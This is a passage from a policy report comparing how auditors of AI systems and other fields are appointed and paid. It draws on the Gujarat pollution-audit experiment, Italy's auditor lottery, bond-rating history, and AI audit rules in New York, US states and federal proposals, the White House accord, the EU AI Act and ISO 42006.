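Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show what each would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test them separately, and they also depend on one another. A plant that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, even if a pool pays the fee. Without repeat measurements, a well-paid auditor can skip the work and keep the money. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, random assignment won't produce a proper audit.

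There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When its auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

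Gujarat adopted a version of the new system across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so plants no longer choose their own, but according to J-PAL they still pay a fixed fee for their audits. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. Neither organisation gives figures on how truthful the audits have been since.

An Italian reform gives better evidence on the effect of changing only how auditors are assigned. Until 2011, mayors could choose the auditors of their towns' budgets. The government then replaced this choice with a lottery and left the auditors' duties and pay rules unchanged. The lottery took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ended, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that switched early with those that switched later. Under the lottery, debt repayments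 rose by 9 percent and net budget surpluses by 8 percent.

This suggests that preventing the audited body from choosing its auditor can help even if the payment rules stay the same. But the lottery also attracted almost 14,000 new candidates and nearly ended reappointments, which 57 percent of auditors had previously received. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. The reform was partly reversed in 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

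### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies, to which Zeltser compared AIUC, haven't always charged the companies whose bonds they rate. Moody's began charging those companies in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging the companies instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

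In an earlier summary with the same title, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. The rise lowered issuers' borrowing costs by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring it higher fees.

Nobody assigned the payment models at random, so this is an observational study. Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out anything that affected both agencies equally, such as a recession. It can't rule out another change at S&P in 1974, but such a change would also have to explain why only certain bonds got better ratings.

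The comparison can't show which ratings were right, because S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines both agencies' switches to issuer payment and finds that they became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. It argues that issuers share more private information with an agency they pay. The higher ratings are therefore good evidence that payment affects findings, but much weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate, a question that repeat measurements settled in Gujarat.

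Later comparisons don't clearly favour either payment model. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

### What carries over to AI audits

A pollution reading has a correct value, which a second engineer can check with the same equipment. Some findings about AI agents can be checked in a similar way, since another team could repeat the refund shop's stop test or try the forbidden payments again. But no instrument can check METR's judgement that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, and a year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that it was right.

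This makes accuracy pay risky for such judgements. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator, they would have a reason to guess the other's answer. Planted faults are a partial substitute. The Italian result is encouraging for AI because random assignment doesn't need a correct answer, and because municipal auditors also make judgements that are harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

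A lottery needs enough competent candidates. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and Italy has over 150,000 accountants who can work as auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, describes AI auditing as a field of a few small organisations with different specialisms. A lottery for an audit of biological risks, SecureBio's field, might have only one or two entrants. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's affairs, as evaluators do at AI companies.

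In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, though about 30 percent of the study's plants still filed nothing in a given year. AI companies, by contrast, mostly give auditors access voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid damaging findings because access to future models depends on good relations with the developer. METR could face this pressure at Anthropic even without a fee. A pooled fund wouldn't remove the pressure unless the company also lost the power to refuse access. GovAI recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, which would at least make a later refusal easier to see.

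### Alternatives to the auditee-pays model

According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most AI assessment organisations. In an appendix, they list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well each works. The table adds an objection to each alternative and includes another option, from UK financial regulation, in which the regulator chooses the auditor and the company pays.

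| Model | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator-run pool | Companies pay into a fund, which pays the auditors | It needs a law to make companies pay and an administrator who can recognise a good auditor |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator chooses the auditor and the company pays | It does little about the shortage of auditors |
| Industry levy | AI companies fund audits through a shared body | If the levy is voluntary, companies can stop paying |
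| Payment by insurers | The company's insurer hires the auditor | The insurer may earn more by not looking |
| Payment by business users | Companies that use the AI system hire the auditor | Users may also want a lenient verdict |

The appendix also mentions hybrids of these models, which could share the costs but might also combine the weaknesses.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a pool. AI companies would have to pay fees in advance, and an administrator that neither they nor the evaluators control would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat assessments that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. This reserve could pay for checks like those the engineering colleges made in Gujarat.

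Kalkar and colleagues point to American drug companies, whose fees have helped fund the government's review of their products since 1992. Their other main precedent, the PCAOB, is not as close a parallel, because its compulsory fees pay for oversight of auditors, while listed companies still hire the auditors themselves. A voluntary fund would be easier to start but less secure. Meta, for example, put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta for further money.

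Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers or regulators especially promising because insurers need accurate estimates of risk. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, a competent customer may overpay because the insurer can't tell it apart from riskier ones. Better monitoring would lower that customer's premium, so an insurer acting alone buys none, because it would pay for the monitoring and then lose income. An insurer that used audits to turn away dangerous customers might have more reason to pay for them.

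Users have their own reasons to want a favourable verdict. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors may have wanted those upgrades because a better rating let them hold risky bonds with less capital in reserve. Similarly, the refund shop might prefer an auditor who grants stage 4 easily, since it could then employ fewer people to handle refunds. Kalkar and colleagues also object to charging end users, arguing that AI companies create the risks, know most about them and profit from the products.

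None of these arrangements appears to be in full use for AI. Kalkar and colleagues reported in November 2026 that frontier companies still choose and pay their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and AIUC are partial exceptions. The Institute uses public money to test AI models, but developers decide whether to give it access. AIUC tests agents that it may later insure, but the vendor chooses the auditor for the rest of the certification.

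A certification scheme for agents could run a trial without a new law. It could let half of the vendors choose and pay their auditors, and assign and pay auditors for the other half. It would then repeat one stop or permission test on each agent. If false passes fell from 29 to 5 percent, as false reports of compliance did in Gujarat, a trial with about 40 agents in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Testing each part of the new arrangement separately would take more agents. If repeat checks reduced false passes from 15 to 5 percent, for example, the trial would need about 140 agents in each group. There are far too few frontier AI companies for such a trial, but there may soon be enough agent vendors.

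## What laws and agreements require of an auditor

In the Gujarat experiment, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. Most rules for AI audits leave both to the audited organization. Some rules list the ties that disqualify an auditor, while others ask for an "independent" auditor without defining the word.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, has the longest record. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer may use this software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and notify candidates who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

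The department's rules describe an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. They exclude anyone who:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

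This definition is fairly strict. It would stop a firm that built a hiring tool from ever auditing that tool. But the bans on jobs and financial interests end with the audit, so an auditor could join the vendor a week later. The rules set no minimum qualifications, and the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

The ban on "using" the tool would also be hard to transfer to general-purpose AI, because many auditors use Claude or ChatGPT in their own work, while few use a hiring tool. By analogy, the ban would exclude Accenture from audits of Claude, because Accenture's developers use Claude and its consultants help clients adopt it. Read literally, it would exclude METR too, because METR's staff used Anthropic's models while assessing the company.

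Local Law 144 requires a narrow audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer may publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

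Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for them on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 percent).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided the law doesn't apply to them. The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that believes its recruiters make up their own minds therefore needs no audit, even if those recruiters almost always follow the score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell an exempt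 employer from one that ignores the law.

After interviewing 16 experts and practitioners, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues similarly found in *Auditing Work* (2024) that the law doesn't make clear enough which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors, vendors and employers therefore have to settle both questions among themselves.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review of the city's record. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. One reason may be that the city's 311 hotline misdirected 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls about such tools. Applicants also rarely know that software has scored them. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential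 cases at the same companies. Some of these may turn out to be lawful, but a few borderline judgements can't explain such a large difference.

A careful definition of independence evidently achieves little if employers can decide that they don't need an auditor and the regulator seldom checks.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

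1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

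The accord lets the companies hire either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", so they could satisfy it with a set of measurements, without a full audit. OpenAI has already counted its agreements with outside evaluators towards its commitments.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later.

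The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, calls this a critical gap and warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties before work begins, use published methods and undergo outside quality reviews.

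Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Desai also calls AIUC's joint offering with the AICPA a promising step, and that offering could bring Schellman work as an AIUC-1 auditor. The gap is still real, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator who does not sell audits, makes a related criticism. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

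The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, after a meeting with the companies, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
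| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies' promised deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before their deadline for having the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. Hiring them first could be useful if they comment on the draft standards, but they would then be judging controls they had helped to shape. The audits have no deadline, so the board committees could hold their first reviews without any outside findings. A company could also sign a contract with an auditor and meet every deadline without being audited.

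### State laws on frontier models

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually, so the auditor can compare the company's conduct with it. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the California measures, so it is not a neutral judge of how well these measures will work.

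California has required less of developers so far. Since January 1, 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has required large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

In 2026, California's legislators worked on two bills to regulate AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would check developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting an AI audit. A register would let the state exclude an auditor who had falsified a report, which nobody can do under the White House accord. However,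 registration alone is little evidence of competence, so the standards that the working groups write will matter a great deal.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a law for licensing verification organisations, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

Illinois has created demand for audits, while California and Virginia are working on rules for auditors. A developer that operates in all three states could need its Illinois auditor to register in California and obtain a licence in Virginia. That would raise costs in a field with few auditors, unless the states recognise one another's approvals.

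### Federal proposals

No federal law requires audits of frontier models. The most detailed definition of such an audit comes from a discussion draft of June 2, 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Under the draft, licensed verification organisations would do the audits. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year, including affiliates. The operations count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by calling part of the training an update.

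The auditor would check whether the developer complies with the act's sections on transparency and audits. It would also judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both.

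This definition is hard for an auditor to apply. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and a disaster would cost $1 trillion (the figures are invented). If the auditor puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Two honest auditors could easily disagree by that much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. An auditor could check compliance with a published framework much more reliably.

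The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, which could displace the Illinois audits. Under the draft, a federal centre for AI standards would analyse the auditors' reports, so it could notice if one firm's audits were consistently more lenient than the others'.

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike the outside evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI, they would not depend on the company for their next contract.

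### When the EU requires an outside body

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk system on the market. The assessment is a check that the system meets the act's requirements, but an outsider doesn't always carry it out. Article 43 provides three routes:

- **Most listed uses:** for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself.
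- **Biometrics:** the provider may assess itself if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the European Commission's request. If it doesn't, or if no such standards exist, it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.
- **Regulated products:** for AI in products such as lifts and toys, the provider follows the existing rules for that product, which sometimes require a notified body.

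In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Hiring software therefore needs an outside auditor in New York City but not in the EU. The European check is much broader. It covers risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, while New York's mainly covers selection rates.

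If a notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can also ask for access to the trained model after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking. It must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not have helped design, market or use the system, and it must not do consultancy work that conflicts with its independence. These rules would exclude a firm that sold a rival agent, a conflict not mentioned in New York's definition.

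The provider usually chooses and pays its notified body. But for biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place, so the provider can't choose a lenient assessor.

None of these requirements applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Evidence on how well notified bodies assess AI will therefore take at least another year to appear.

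General-purpose models have different rules. Under a voluntary EU code of practice published in July 2025, developers of the riskiest ones are expected to bring in qualified outside evaluators. A developer may go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason not to search very hard.

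### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The main addition is that the audit team needs to understand AI technology and its risks as well as how to run an audit.

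The general standard contains most of the rules on independence. A certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems, and it must wait two years after carrying out internal audits on a management system before certifying it. Anyone who advised a client must also stay off that client's audits for two years. Under the standard, a certifier's income from its clients counts as a potential threat to its impartiality, which the certifier must manage but need not remove.

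An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, then checks the certifier by reviewing its procedures and watching some of its audits. Certifiers therefore get closer supervision than New York's bias auditors. But a vendor could hold an ISO 42001 certificate even if its refund agent's stop button fails, as long as it has a sound process for finding and correcting such faults.

### The rules compared

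The table leaves out the federal proposals because they aren't law. The entries for the EU cover only assessments by a notified body.

| Rule | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Barred ties | What must be public | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Work on or use of the tool; a job or financial interest in either company | Summary of results | Nobody |
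| White House accord | AI company | AI company, presumably | "Independent", with no definition | Nothing specified | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, presumably | Must be an independent third party | Audit results, under the act's publication rules | No known licensing scheme |
| EU AI Act | Provider, except for some public authorities' systems | Provider | Design, marketing or use of the system; conflicting consultancy; economic ties to the provider or its rivals | For many listed uses, a register entry with the certificate | National authority |
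| ISO/IEC 42006 with 17021-1 | Company seeking the certificate | The same company | Consultancy; recent internal audits | Certificate's status and scope, at least on request | Accreditation body |

All five still largely let the audited organization pay its auditor. Europe and the ISO standards have the strictest bans on other ties between the two, and the strongest checks on auditors. New York's strength is its publication requirement, at least as written. A buyer can learn from an EU register entry that a system passed, but a New York summary includes the actual figures, so readers can judge the result, which the law doesn't grade.

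### Autonomy in these rules

None of these rules sets a permitted autonomy level, so an auditor could fully comply with any of them without deciding whether the refund agent should ask for approval before it pays.

Human involvement affects how some of these laws and proposals apply. Local Law 144 may not cover a tool if the recruiter also weighs other evidence, and in that case no auditor tests whether the recruiter ever disagrees with the tool. The federal discussion draft treats a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight" as a possible catastrophe only if it would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The AI Act requires human oversight to suit a high-risk system's autonomy but doesn't grade that autonomy.

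The AI Act comes closest to setting a limit by requiring a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which includes an unplanned change that affects compliance with the act's requirements. Removing the step at which a person approves a high-risk system's decisions could well qualify, because it would weaken the human oversight that the original assessment covered. For most listed uses, though, the provider itself would decide whether the change qualifies and carry out any new assessment.
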